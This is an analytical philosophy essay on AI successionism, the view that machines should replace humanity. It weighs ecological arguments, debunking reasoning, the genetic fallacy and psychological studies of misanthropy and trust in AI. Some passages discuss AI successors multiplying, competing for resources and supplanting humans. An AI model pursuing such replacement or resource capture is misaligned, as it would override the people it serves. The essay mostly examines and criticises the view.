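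He could reply that it would be foolish to dismantle a cooling system that has worked for billions of years without first testing another. Cautious machines might well leave the forests alone for this reason, but only until they had a substitute they trusted. Lovelock expected life like ours to give way to electronic life eventually.

Even if machines always needed living things to cool the planet, they would need only the species that did the cooling, perhaps just plankton and a few kinds of fast-growing tree. The machines would have no use for the Rodrigues warbler. Naess would call them shallow ecologists, who protect nature only as far as it serves their own health and prosperity.

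People already have better reasons than Lovelock's machines to look after the Earth. We depend on other living things for food and oxygen as well as for a tolerable climate, and we have damaged them anyway. The machines would do better only if they were wiser or more patient than we are, and their need for a cool planet doesn't show that they would be.

### What machines would need

Dietrich barely uses one good ecological argument, that machines don't need food. Farms take up nearly half of the world's habitable land. If machines replaced eight billion people, most of that land could go back to forest and grassland, and nobody would trawl the sea for fish.

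But machines would need energy, land and minerals, and unlike animals, they would not need clean rivers or healthy soil. Even the oxygen and moisture that animals need to live would corrode machines' metal parts. A machine would therefore have no reason to avoid poisoning a river unless it cared about the fish.

The International Energy Agency, in its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. AI is the main reason for the growth, but data centres also store photographs and stream films.

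These figures are a poor guide to the distant future. Hardly anything grows for decades at the projected rate of about 15% a year, which would have data centres using as much electricity by the mid-2050s as the whole world did in 2024. Machines could also become far more efficient. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence doesn't have to use much power. And today's data centres mostly do what people pay for, whereas successors would have purposes of their own.

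The number of machines matters more than how much each one uses. People can eat only so much and take years to grow up, whereas machines could multiply as fast as factories could build them, and each one might find a use for more power. If Sutton is right that the most intelligent things gain resources over time, machines would compete for land with forests, which have already lost much of theirs to people.

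Successors might instead leave the Earth and mine asteroids. This would be the best outcome for someone who wanted both more minds and more wilderness. But it would depend on the machines choosing to go, and it isn't clear why humans would have to disappear first.

People could also free a great deal of land themselves by giving up animal farming. In 1998, Callicott could think of no cultural change as easy that would do more ecological good. Persuading everyone would be hard, as the growth in animal slaughter shows, but giving up animal farming would be a much smaller change than replacing the human race.

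### What an ecocentrist could ask of a successor

An ecocentrist would want a successor to follow at least the third and fourth principles of the platform, but both are harder to apply to machines. If electricity is a vital need for machines, a machine that made a billion copies of itself would create a billion vital needs. Machines would therefore need a strict limit on their numbers too. Successionists who want to fill the universe with minds would have to leave at least one planet unfilled.

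The successor would also have to protect species it had no use for and leave large areas of wilderness alone. Naess and Sessions wanted these areas to be big enough for new species of plants and animals to keep evolving, and most existing reserves are too small for that. In *Deep Ecology Platform*, the ecologist Stan Rowe rewrote the principles more strictly and left out the exception for vital needs. He also gave value to the inorganic parts of the Earth, but he meant the parts of living ecosystems, so a server farm would not qualify just by being inorganic.

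Naess would have had doubts about replacing humanity with AI. He welcomed new technology, but he wanted "extreme caution" towards overall plans for the future, because people know so little about how living things depend on one another. He thought of organisms as knots in a net, whose relations to everything else partly make them what they are. On this view, cleverer machines that took humanity's place would have different relations to everything around them, and nobody could be sure what else would change.

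Leopold wanted humans to stop behaving as conquerors of the land and become ordinary members of its community. An ecocentrist who objects to humans running the Earth for their own benefit has no reason to want a more capable ruler, unless that ruler would give up most of its control. If machines were willing to give up that control, they could help a smaller human population do the same.

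## When the cause of a belief counts against it

Many people would reject Dietrich's proposal without looking at a single figure about extinctions or machines. They would say that only someone who hated people could want to replace them, and leave it there. Logic textbooks call this the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. ("Genetic" here refers to genesis, or origin, and has nothing to do with genes.)

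Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would lose her seat otherwise. Her motive doesn't show that the position is wrong. If the position had cost her donations instead, we might admire her courage, but that wouldn't show that she was right. Some textbooks count inferring that the position is right from her courage as a genetic fallacy too.

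Benatar was avoiding the genetic fallacy when he said that opponents of smoking needn't worry that the Nazis opposed it too. The philosopher Maarten Boudry uses the same example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), explaining that the history of smoking bans is irrelevant because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Often we have no such evidence. If a friend claims that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he has delusions of persecution, you stop taking the claim seriously, although the CIA might still be listening. People who use Ouija boards push the glass themselves, with muscle movements too small for them to notice. Once you know this, the messages are no longer a reason to believe in ghosts.

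Boudry thinks we can call a belief's origin irrelevant only if we have "rock-solid" independent support for the belief. This is too strict. If the deluded friend showed us a photograph of a man opening the junction box outside his flat, the photograph would be some evidence, though far from rock-solid, and it would be sensible to find out who the man was.

A belief's origin can also count in its favour. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that we trust the moves of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue because we know how its program searches for them, even though we couldn't check them ourselves.

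### Kahane's scheme

Philosophers call an argument that undermines a belief by explaining where it came from a debunking argument. They have used such arguments against beliefs about religion, colour, time and even ordinary objects, as Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, notes. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the basic form, in which S is a person, p is what they believe and X is a cause:

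1. Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process, meaning one that does not track the truth.
3. Therefore, S's belief that p is unjustified.

Roughly, a process tracks the truth if it tends to make people believe a claim when the claim is true and not when it is false. Tossing a coin to decide what to believe does not track the truth, and neither does the devotion of a mother who would admire whatever her son did. Beliefs formed in these ways can be right only by coincidence, and *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* explains that this is why learning about their cause takes away the justification for them.

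The causal premise holds only if the off-track cause explains the belief so completely that it leaves no room for anything that tracks the truth. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no objection to relativity.

Kahane's main example is a theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease played a part, it may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Or it may have given him the idea and made him look for good reasons, which then kept him convinced. Neither would discredit him, unless the disease also made bad reasons look good to him.

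So a critic who uses the scheme against a successionist needs evidence that contempt for people explains the successionist's belief in this strong sense. Showing that the successionist despises people isn't enough. What motivates actual successionists is a question for psychology.

Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose the thermometer on your wall says 30 degrees, and you discover that the needle has been stuck there for years. The discovery undercuts your reason for believing that the room is at 30 degrees, but the room may still be that warm. To show that it isn't, you would need other evidence, such as ice on the inside of the window.

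Klement makes the same point about the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right half the time. A belief's origin makes the belief likely to be false only if the process that produced it is usually wrong, as when a teenager believes the reverse of whatever his parents believe. Such processes are rare. So a critic who shows that a misanthrope condemns humanity out of bitterness hasn't shown that humanity is good.

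### A bitter witness

Clive has been bitter since his divorce. If humanity is bad, there is a 0.9 chance that he will say so, and if humanity is decent, there is also a 0.9 chance that he will call it bad. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly his opinion supports the charge, is the first number divided by the second:

0.9 / 0.9 = 1

A ratio of 1 means that his opinion is no evidence. Suppose there were 100 planets, half with a bad species and half with a decent one, and each had a Clive. 45 of the 50 Clives would condemn the species in each group. If all you know about a planet is that its Clive condemned the species, the chance that the species is bad is 45 in 90, or 50%, the same as before he spoke.

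Dora is harsh too, but she pays attention. She would condemn a bad species with probability 0.9 and a decent one with probability 0.3, so her condemnation has a likelihood ratio of 3. Given 50 bad species and 50 decent ones, she would condemn 45 of the bad and 15 of the decent, so a species she condemns has a 45 in 60, or 75%, chance of being bad.

| | Chance of condemning a bad species | Chance of condemning a decent species | Likelihood ratio | Chance the species is bad, up from 50% | Chance the species is bad, up from 20% |
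|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% (no change) | 20% (no change) |
| Dora | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% | 43% |

As the last column shows, Dora's opinion shouldn't settle the matter for someone who started out thinking humanity was probably decent. Her praise would also be informative, since she would praise only 5 of the 50 bad species but 35 of the 50 decent ones. Clive's praise, like his condemnation, would be uninformative.

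If people say that morality is declining whether or not it is, as Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys suggest, then a thousand people like Clive are little better evidence of decline than one. A second person like Dora would help, but only if she had made up her own mind. She would add very little if both had watched the same news programme.

Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who says that if evolution would have given us all some attitude even if it were not justified, the fact that we all have it can't be a reason to think it justified. In effect, that fact has a likelihood ratio of 1. Parfit concludes that whether the attitude is justified remains an open question. Kahane thinks this is sometimes too generous, because if the attitude was our only basis for a belief, we no longer have any justification for that belief.

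Now suppose Clive hands you the records of his planet's slaughterhouses, and you find that they are accurate and complete. Suppose too that such records are four times as likely if the species is bad as if it isn't. If you were 50% confident that the species is bad, you should now be 80% confident. Clive's bitterness doesn't change this, because the records would be the same if a stranger had given them to you.

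Dora's better judgement makes no difference either. If she gave you the same records and had nothing else to go on, you should still be at 80%, because raising the figure again for her opinion would count the same evidence twice.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains this effect with a sprinkler that runs only at night. If you know only that it is night, the path outside is more likely to be slippery. But once you know that the sprinkler is on, the time of day tells you nothing more about the path. In the same way, once you fully understand an argument, learning who made it should hardly affect whether you believe the conclusion:

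P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The left side is the probability that a claim is true given both the argument for it and an expert's belief in it, and the right side is its probability given the argument alone. Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they only assert their claims, we should believe the geologist much more readily. If both give full, equally good technical arguments and all the references check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

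### A sentiment, an argument and an intuition

Suppose a guest at a dinner party says that humans deserve to go but gives no reason. The other guests have no argument to check, so their only evidence is that he feels this way. The strength of that evidence depends on whether he is more like Clive or Dora. If he is like Clive, they can ignore it. If he is like Dora, it is evidence that humans have behaved badly, but not that they deserve to go, because being good at noticing bad behaviour doesn't make him an authority on what humans deserve.

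Dietrich makes many claims that readers can check, though it would be easy to portray him as a man who dislikes people. The magazine that published his article introduced it with the line "Eric Dietrich looks forward to the extinction of humanity." Dietrich opened his later chapter with a joke by the comedian George Carlin about a species that could have been great but settled for "sneakers with lights in them", followed by a line from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* suggesting that aliens must be intelligent because they have never tried to contact us.

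Whether or not the jokes reveal real contempt, the Red List includes the same number of species at risk of extinction, and the evidence about stepfathers is weaker than Dietrich thinks. Readers can find everything wrong with these premises without knowing anything about him.

Dietrich comments on other people's motives too when he says that many people embrace the view that rape is about violence rather than sex "simply because, emotionally, it seems right". On its own, this remark would be like his critics' dismissal of him as a misanthrope. But he also gives evidence about the ages of victims and attackers, so Coyne and others could dispute it.

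Other parts of Dietrich's argument are harder to check. Readers have only his sense of the balance to support the claim that depravity outweighs human goodness, so it matters how he came by it. Someone who has spent years reading about child abuse and rape might feel that depravity outweighed goodness whether or not it did. The same goes for his claims that the machines would be a "vast improvement" on us, and that our level of intelligence is worth preserving but we are not. A critic can fairly ask where these judgements came from, as long as she doesn't treat the answer as an objection to the rest of the argument. Even if contempt explains Dietrich's sense of the balance, a reader may share it for other reasons.

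Some people would start from the intuition that a world of kind machines would be better than ours, without arguing for it. Debunking arguments are most useful against beliefs like this. As Kahane says, reasons eventually run out, and in questions of value they often run out quickly. When someone's only support for a belief is that it seems true, a good explanation of why it would seem true even if it were false removes that support.

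We can test the intuition by changing the example. We can first ask the person to compare the kind machines with humans who are just as kind, healthy and long-lived, so that Shiller's complaints about joint pain don't affect her answer. If she now has no preference, her intuition seems to depend on kindness, as she said it did. We can then ask about machines that are as cruel as we are. If she prefers even these to humans, she probably just likes the idea of a world without people, much as the devoted mother likes whatever her son does.

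The second result would take away her reason for thinking the machines' world better, but it wouldn't show that our world is better. Kahane asks why anyone would look for another justification for a belief that rested only on a discredited intuition. That seems right for a private hunch, but Shiller has published an argument for much the same conclusion, which could still persuade her. Other people's preference for a human world may also have off-track causes, and a critic who applies the scheme to successionists has to be willing to apply it to those people too.

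### When debunking goes too far

A critic might blame the intuition on evolution instead of bitterness. Evolution favours beliefs that help us to survive and reproduce, and many philosophers doubt that it also favours true beliefs about what is good. But Kahane warns that this kind of argument is hard to limit to the beliefs a critic wants to reject. The utilitarian Peter Singer thinks that impartial concern for everyone is safe from it, because evolution would favour only concern for relatives and for people who might return a favour. Kahane compares this to telling a man who counts the blades of grass in his garden that his garden is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. If counting the grass in one garden is pointless, so is counting the rest. Kahane's point is that if evolution discredits our concern for relatives, extending that concern to everyone doesn't justify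 it.

Dietrich's Copernican turn is open to the same objection. It starts from a child's conviction that she matters, which evolution would be expected to give her whether or not it is true. If that discredits the conviction, it also discredits the conclusion she draws from it, that other people matter too. Dietrich uses that conclusion as the standard for judging that humans fall short and machines are superior. Shiller faces the objection as well, because he judges lives by how well they go, and Kahane regards the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad as some of the most obvious targets for an evolutionary argument.

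This would do little to help the critic, however, because if she can no longer assume that pain is bad or that other people matter, she has also lost her reasons for objecting to human extinction. Kahane adds that evolutionary arguments of this kind assume that there are facts about value independent of what anyone cares about. If there are no such facts, evolution cannot have led us to wrong beliefs about them.

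Arguments about bitterness apply only to bitter people, and they don't need such a strong assumption about value. Someone who thinks that what is good depends on what people care about can still say that Clive, in the first year after his divorce, is a poor judge of what he himself cares about.

### What a painful experience can reveal

A woman grew up in a children's home where the staff beat the children and the neighbours pretended not to hear. At forty, she thinks people are bad. Someone could easily say she believes this only because of what happened to her, and treat the belief as an injury rather than an opinion.

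But what happened to her is also her evidence. The staff's cruelty to her caused her to believe that they were cruel. Klement points out that when a fact causes someone to believe it, the belief's origin guarantees that it is true. The same holds for someone who believes a cat is on a mat because he sees it there in good light. This wouldn't persuade someone who doubted that the beatings took place, because he would first need to know that they did, but it shows that a belief can come from pain and still be knowledge.

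Her childhood is some evidence for her belief about people in general, but it shouldn't settle the question. Suppose 30% of children's homes would be brutal if people were mostly callous, and 10% if they were mostly decent. Then her childhood was three times as likely in a callous society as in a decent one, which makes it exactly as informative as Dora's opinion. It must feel like far stronger evidence to her because she remembers it so vividly. But she learned a great deal about one home from ten years of beatings, and not much about how many others were like it.

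The experience may also affect how she sees people now. If she learned to expect every adult to hit her, she may see a threat in a tired bus driver's face. She would then be a reliable witness to what happened in the home, but not to how strangers behave today.

People who have had easy lives can be unreliable too. A man whom everyone has always treated well would probably call humanity decent whether or not it was, which makes him a cheerful Clive. If inspectors had listened only to calm and contented people, such as the neighbours, they would never have found out about the home. The woman also knows things they don't, such as which questions to ask the children and when. Her experience may direct other people's attention to evidence they can check for themselves, as Marx's illness may have directed his.

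### Trust, selection and power

Clive's motives didn't matter when he handed over complete and accurate records, but people often can't check what they hear. Suppose an engineer at an AI company says his tests show that a new model is kinder than any human he has met, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. If he longs for machines to replace us, he might have said the same about a worse model. He needn't be lying, because someone who badly wants a machine to be kind will tend to see kindness in an ambiguous answer. The best solution is to let other people run the tests, because then his hopes would hardly matter.

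Selected evidence can also mislead, even when every item is true. Suppose researchers have published a hundred good studies of how people behave, and at least ten would be unflattering even if humanity were decent. A misanthrope who presents ten unflattering studies has given no evidence that humanity is bad, because he could have found ten whether or not it was. Ten studies chosen at random, all unflattering, would be much stronger evidence.

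A reader's comment on the Blog of the APA article extends this to whole arguments. If clever people could argue either side equally well, but everyone who bothers to argue is biased in the same direction, the existence of a good case doesn't make the conclusion more probable. Yudkowsky likewise accepts that hearing what evidence someone considered doesn't tell us what they missed, which is one reason he still gives the geologist a small advantage.

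A misanthrope's motive is therefore a reason to look for evidence he has left out. Someone who knew that Dietrich despised people might search harder for research more favorable to them, and would find Nobes's lower figures for stepfathers and the lost-wallet experiments. That research would count against Dietrich's argument just as much if he had overlooked it by accident.

Motives matter most when we decide whom to put in charge. Voters who like a politician's position on gun control have a reason to vote for somebody else if they learn that she adopted it to keep her seat, because she may drop it when the polls change. Her motive gives them no reason to abandon the position themselves.

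Suppose two people apply to run a laboratory that might one day build AI successors, and both endorse Shiller's paper. One found its argument convincing, while the other has always despised people and was delighted to find a philosopher who seemed to agree. Shiller rules out forcing replacement on anyone. The first applicant would probably respect that condition and would give up the project if someone refuted the paper, but the second might do neither.

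The laboratory's board can turn the second applicant down without deciding whether Shiller is right. It doesn't need proof of the applicant's contempt either, because appointing him by mistake could do everyone far more harm than losing the job would do him. But the board shouldn't look only for contempt, since a man who loves people and sincerely believes they would be happier if machines took over might be just as willing to help that happen without asking them.

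## What is known about why people hold these views

Contempt for people might lead to successionism, follow from it, or just occur in some of the same people. Psychologists have studied people who think it wrong to have children and people who trust machines more than humans, but neither group is the same as people who want AI successors. The most detailed theory about successionists themselves comes from an essay, which gives misanthropy only a secondary role.

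### Easing the strain of building AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published in October 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit examines why successionism might spread, leaving aside whether it is true. He bases his explanation on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. Most people who build advanced AI have heard the argument that humans could lose control of it, and they also want to think of themselves as good. An engineer who believes that her work might end humanity will find it hard to believe that she is a good person. If she comes to believe that AI successors would be wonderful, the two beliefs no longer conflict, and she can think of herself as a hero.

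Kulveit lists four other sources of strain: sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, fear of being on the losing side of history, and the clash between warnings about AI and a general faith in technology. These could affect people who have never worked in AI, but he expects the strain to be worst for those closest to the work, and to grow as human-level AI approaches. Successionism is one way to relieve it. The engineer could also tell herself that the risk is low, or that responsible people should build the technology before irresponsible ones do. Kulveit thinks successionism is less common than these alternatives.

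Misanthropy is one existing idea that people can use to build such a view. If they see humans as cruel and irrational apes, the risk of losing them is less dreadful. Kulveit quotes a post in which Faggella wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be "a dumbass ending for earth life". Guilt about animals and the environment can also lead people to think it would be fair for something better to replace us. But in the discussion below the essay, Kulveit called misanthropy unattractive and included it among the ideas that can't explain the spread of successionism. In his account, the engineer feels the strain first, and a low opinion of people then helps to ease it.

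Kulveit's theory fits some successionists better than others. Sutton's remark that the present situation is pretty bad, for example, makes the possible loss seem smaller. A person under strain might well say this, but so might someone who simply believed it. The theory fits Dietrich, the successionist who argues most openly from human wickedness, much less well. He is a philosopher who expected a long wait for machines as intelligent as humans, so he had little reason to worry about building them. Kulveit could answer that he is explaining why the view spreads, not why each person first adopted it, but the theory would still hardly cover Dietrich.

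One reader doubted that successionists feel the strain. He suggested that most of them assume technology will turn out well and never seriously consider what could go wrong. The AI company employee who told Vox's reporter that he was at peace with humans not surviving could fit either theory, since he may have found peace after years of worry or may never have worried.

### Objections to the theory

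Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate essays: a neutral one about how ideologies spread, a reply to successionism, and only then an account of why successionism spreads. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* includes a short appendix of counterarguments, one of which is that most people want their children to inherit the future, but Kulveit says a full reply is beyond its scope.

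Ngo also thought someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Another reader cited as an example the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they have a secret and important insight. Kulveit partly agreed, saying he had similar concerns about belief in AI doom and some notes for an essay on it, but that other writers had already covered the subject. He defended using a real ideology as his example, because readers otherwise find the general theory hard to follow, but conceded that he could have used several.

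Ngo's point about AI safety is a stronger objection to the theory than his complaint about manners, which doesn't affect whether the theory is true. If people can relieve the same strain by joining the successionists, by campaigning against them or by deciding that the risk is low, the strain doesn't explain why anyone chooses successionism in particular. Kulveit would need to say which people are likely to respond in each way.

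The reader who mentioned Cowen also worried that explanations of this kind could undermine almost any belief if we ignore the possibility that people reasoned their way to it, since many true beliefs are also comforting. This reader expected arguments about value and consciousness to play a substantial part in most successionists' views.

Kulveit replied that he wasn't offering a theory of all beliefs. Some, such as the idea that drivers should stop at red lights, spread because they are useful. Successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve a practical problem, and ethics is so difficult that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He therefore expects many people to choose the position that suits them. He added that close to no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. Dietrich and Shiller do endorse replacing humanity,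 but they are only two philosophers.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the theory proves too much. But it assumes that the arguments for successionism are too weak to have persuaded many people, which a successionist would deny. So the theory will seem most convincing to readers who already agree with Kulveit about successionism. He reports no survey, interviews or experiment that might persuade other readers.

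### Betrayal and resentment

In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates explains misanthropy as the result of repeated disappointment. A man who knows little about people trusts someone completely, then finds him to be false. After this happens several times, especially with his closest friends, he hates everyone and thinks there is no good in anybody. Socrates thinks the man's mistake was to trust people without understanding them. If he had understood them, he would have known that very good and very bad people are both rare, just as very tall and very short people are.

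If Plato is right, misanthropes started out trusting people more than most of us do. This may be true of some, but it doesn't fit the woman from the children's home, who never had much chance to trust the staff. It also doesn't fit someone who condemns humanity after reading about factory farms, unless he had expected farmers to behave very well.

Plato's account is more useful as a warning about what a disappointed person may do next. Someone betrayed by his friends may put his faith in machines, which he thinks will never lie to him. If he knows as little about machines as he did about his friends, he is making the same mistake.

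In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche argued that weak people who resented the strong but could not strike back took revenge by calling them evil, and then called their own weakness goodness. He compared them to lambs who condemn birds of prey for eating lambs. Later in the book, he warned that disgust at humanity might one day combine with pity for it, which would produce a will to nothingness. This is a fairly good description of someone who wants humanity to die out because they think people are both wicked and miserable.

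Nietzsche's theory of resentment is harder to apply to successionists. Page co-founded Google and Sutton won his field's highest honour, so neither fits the theory's picture of the weak resenting the strong. A follower of Nietzsche could say that even a billionaire resents having to grow old and die, which might explain the distaste for the human body that Price noticed. But almost everyone has to grow old, so this resentment alone wouldn't explain why so few people want machines to replace them.

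Successionists may have taken some of their ideas from Nietzsche. His character Zarathustra teaches that man is something to be overcome, and Kulveit traces successionists' celebration of the strong replacing the weak partly to Nietzsche.

### Dark traits and low moods

Schönegger (2021), in *What's up with anti-natalists?*, recruited 194 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked how far they agreed with four antinatalist arguments, including a short version of Benatar's misanthropic argument. The participants also answered questions about depression and the "dark triad" of psychopathy (which includes callousness and impulsiveness), Machiavellianism (which includes cynicism and manipulation) and narcissism. Schönegger was measuring ordinary differences in these traits, not diagnosing anyone.

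He reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Agreement with the four arguments together correlated at 0.62 with psychopathy, 0.54 with depression, 0.49 with Machiavellianism and 0.29 with narcissism. The first three are unusually strong for research of this kind. When he surveyed 99 people from the same group about two months later, the correlations were 0.50 for psychopathy and 0.47 for Machiavellianism, but there was no longer one for narcissism.

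Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2022), in *Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs*, put the same four arguments to 448 Americans and used longer questionnaires that divide each trait into parts. People who scored higher on the nastier parts, such as meanness, tended to hold stronger antinatalist beliefs. Boldness, another part of psychopathy, was almost unrelated to agreement with the misanthropic argument. The table gives the correlations for that argument alone, since it is the closest to the successionists' criticism of humanity. The last column uses the nastier part of each trait.

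| | First survey (194 people) | Follow-up (99 people) | Later survey (448 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.26 (meanness) |
| Machiavellianism | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 (antagonism) |
| Narcissism | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.34 (antagonism) |

A correlation of 0.26 is weak enough that anyone who guessed that a particular believer was mean would often be wrong. If scores roughly follow a bell-shaped curve, about 58% of people who are meaner than average agree with the argument more than average, as do about 42% of people who are kinder than average.

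Some of the correlation may also come from how people fill in questionnaires. Schönegger excluded 82 people who couldn't say what one of the arguments had been about. When he put them back in, the correlation with narcissism rose from 0.29 to 0.47, and the one with psychopathy from 0.62 to 0.67. These increases are suspicious because they came from people who hadn't understood the arguments. Agreeing with any of the antinatalist arguments, or with most of the statements about dark traits, raises a person's score, so someone who agrees with everything will score high on both measures. A few such people may have passed the comprehension check. This is less of a worry for depression, because half the statements on that questionnaire count in the opposite direction.

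Agreeing with the misanthropic argument also required little of participants. In the first survey and the later one, the average response to it was close to the middle of a five-point scale. Americans are unlikely to be that undecided about whether having children is wrong. Many participants probably agreed that humans do a lot of harm and paid less attention to the conclusion. Schönegger ran his follow-up early in the COVID-19 pandemic and thought that so much suffering might make people more antinatalist. Agreement with the misanthropic argument instead fell from 2.93 to 2.44, though the people who dropped out may have had different views from those who stayed.

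Even a correlation free of these problems wouldn't show what causes what. Depression could make all human life look bad, but believing that every birth is a wrong could also make someone depressed. Schönegger finds limited evidence for the theory that mildly depressed people see life more accurately than others. He cautiously leans towards thinking that depressed people are worse placed to judge these arguments. He also suggests that the questionnaires may all be measuring something more general, such as a negative attitude to life.

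Meehan and colleagues tested whether mean and Machiavellian people agree with the misanthropic argument because they see the world as dangerous. People who thought the world unsafe did agree with it more, but that belief accounted for only about 0.03 of the 0.26 link between meanness and agreement, and about 0.06 of the 0.32 link between Machiavellianism and agreement.

Schönegger also found that people who agreed with the antinatalist arguments were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in moral dilemmas, with a correlation of 0.40. This suggests that some people may accept these arguments because they are more willing than others to follow an argument to a conclusion most of us find repugnant, rather than because they hate humanity. The same willingness might lead them to accept Shiller's case for replacing humanity.

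In PsyPost's *Dark triad personality traits are more common among those who believe procreation* (2022), Schönegger warned against generalising from his study because he had surveyed only members of the public and had not used a validated questionnaire. *Introduction and validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* describes a better questionnaire that Schönegger, Maier and Bastos later developed in four studies with 1,088 participants.

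A British study found no sign that antinatalists are especially unhappy. *Exploring Psychopathology in Antinatalist and Childfree Individuals* compared 492 adults without children, including 35 who had moral reasons for not wanting any. These 35 were no more distressed than people who wanted children, were undecided, or didn't want them for other reasons. They are probably closer to real antinatalists than people who are paid a little to rate an argument. But with only 35 people in this group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Also, someone who avoids having a child because of climate change may not think that having children is always wrong.

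It is unclear what any of this predicts about successionists. A callous person might find it easier to accept the end of humanity. But he might not care whether machines are happy either, in which case Faggella's hopes for blissful AI would not appeal to him.

### Distrusting people and trusting machines

There is some evidence that people who think badly of humans think better of machines. Molina and Sundar (2024) tested this with online moderation in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*. According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, they showed 676 Americans a social media post and told them whether a moderation system had flagged it as hate speech or a sign of suicidal thoughts. They also told participants that an AI, a human or both together had made the decision. Participants who distrusted other people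 tended to trust the AI's decisions more. The researchers think this is because such people assume that machines are accurate, objective and free of ideological bias.

The university's announcement doesn't report how strong the tendency was, so it may have been slight. *When AI moderates online content* (2022) describes an experiment of the same size on the same kinds of post, in which people overall trusted AI moderators about as much as human ones.

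The results are also hard to apply to successionists. Participants with a lot of experience of information technology trusted the AI less, because they doubted that machines could understand the nuances of language, and most open successionists presumably have that experience too. Conservatives trusted the AI more, which Molina and Sundar suggest may come from distrust of the mainstream media and social media companies. But someone can think that a social media company's staff are biased against him without having a low opinion of humanity.

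Möller, de Vreese and their co-authors surveyed 6,643 people in ten European countries and found that those who trusted institutions more were also more positive about using AI to recommend news and moderate content. This makes sense if people see the AI as a tool of the institution that runs it. The finding counts against the idea that AI appeals mainly to people who have lost faith in everything human. It doesn't contradict Molina and Sundar, because a person can trust the courts and distrust his neighbours. PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study finds trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are unrelated* reports no link between the two kinds of trust.

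More recently, Galindez-Acosta (2025) sides with Molina and Sundar in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, which examines whom people turn to for guidance on decisions. He uses the term "deferred trust" for trust that shifts to AI when people distrust humans. He warns that AI's fluency may lead people to rely on it too much, and acknowledges that his participants were too alike and his scenarios too static to support broad conclusions.

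Even if distrustful people trust AI more, they may trust it only with particular tasks. A shopkeeper who suspects his staff of stealing may buy an electronic till, but he doesn't want it to take over the shop.

### Whether cynics see more clearly

Some people admire cynics because they assume that a low opinion of humanity comes from seeing it clearly. Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht tested this in *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (2019). They found that people expect cynics to be cleverer than others, but in data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics tended to do worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic skills.

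Stavrova and Ehlebracht also found that more competent people tended to be cynical only where their society gave them good reason to be, while less competent people were cynical wherever they lived. The competent people were more like Dora, who condemns bad species much more often than decent ones, and the less competent were more like Clive, who condemns both. The two researchers suggest that cynicism may be a sensible default for someone who finds it hard to tell who is trying to cheat him.

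This is a reason not to defer to someone just because he is cynical. We learn very little about Dietrich from it, since we can't judge one philosopher's reasoning from averages for 200,000 people. The cynicism in question also concerns only how people treat one another, not how they treat animals.

### A study that could tell the explanations apart

None of these studies measured whether people would welcome AI successors. Antinatalists are a poor substitute for people who would, since Benatar himself would object to creating any successor that could suffer. A better study would measure attitudes toward AI successors directly, and would survey the same people several times over some years.

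Researchers could start with computing students, before they choose their first jobs, and follow both those who join AI companies and those who write software for banks or hospitals. They would need to ask separately about machines that govern living people, a voluntary decline in human numbers and a takeover by force, because someone could welcome one and be horrified by another. They would also need separate questions about whether participants think humans are morally bad, dislike humans, expect humans to improve and think human lives go well. Finally, they would ask those building AI how dangerous they think it is and how much this troubles them.

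The order in which people's answers changed would help to separate the main explanations.

| Explanation | What should change first | Who should be most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Successionism eases strain | Discomfort about building AI increases | People who build AI and think it dangerous |
| A low opinion of humanity leads to successionism | Opinion of humanity falls | Misanthropes in any job |
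| Successionists choose to work in AI | Support for successors appears before the first job | Students who go on to AI companies |

If people's opinion of humanity fell only after they became successionists, that would suggest they were looking for reasons to support a view they already held. Kulveit's theory also predicts that worried engineers will feel better after adopting successionism. If successionist engineers were never worried, they probably weren't under any strain.

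Timing alone can mislead, because another factor, such as a bout of depression, might change both someone's opinion of humanity and their view of AI. So the researchers should also run an experiment, randomly assigning participants to read one of three things: an account of the lost wallets, which people returned more often than anyone predicted; a good critique of Shiller's argument; or something unrelated. If reading about the wallets improved people's opinion of humanity but didn't reduce their support for successors, that support probably didn't depend on a low opinion of how people treat strangers. If the critique reduced their support, they were at least responsive to arguments.

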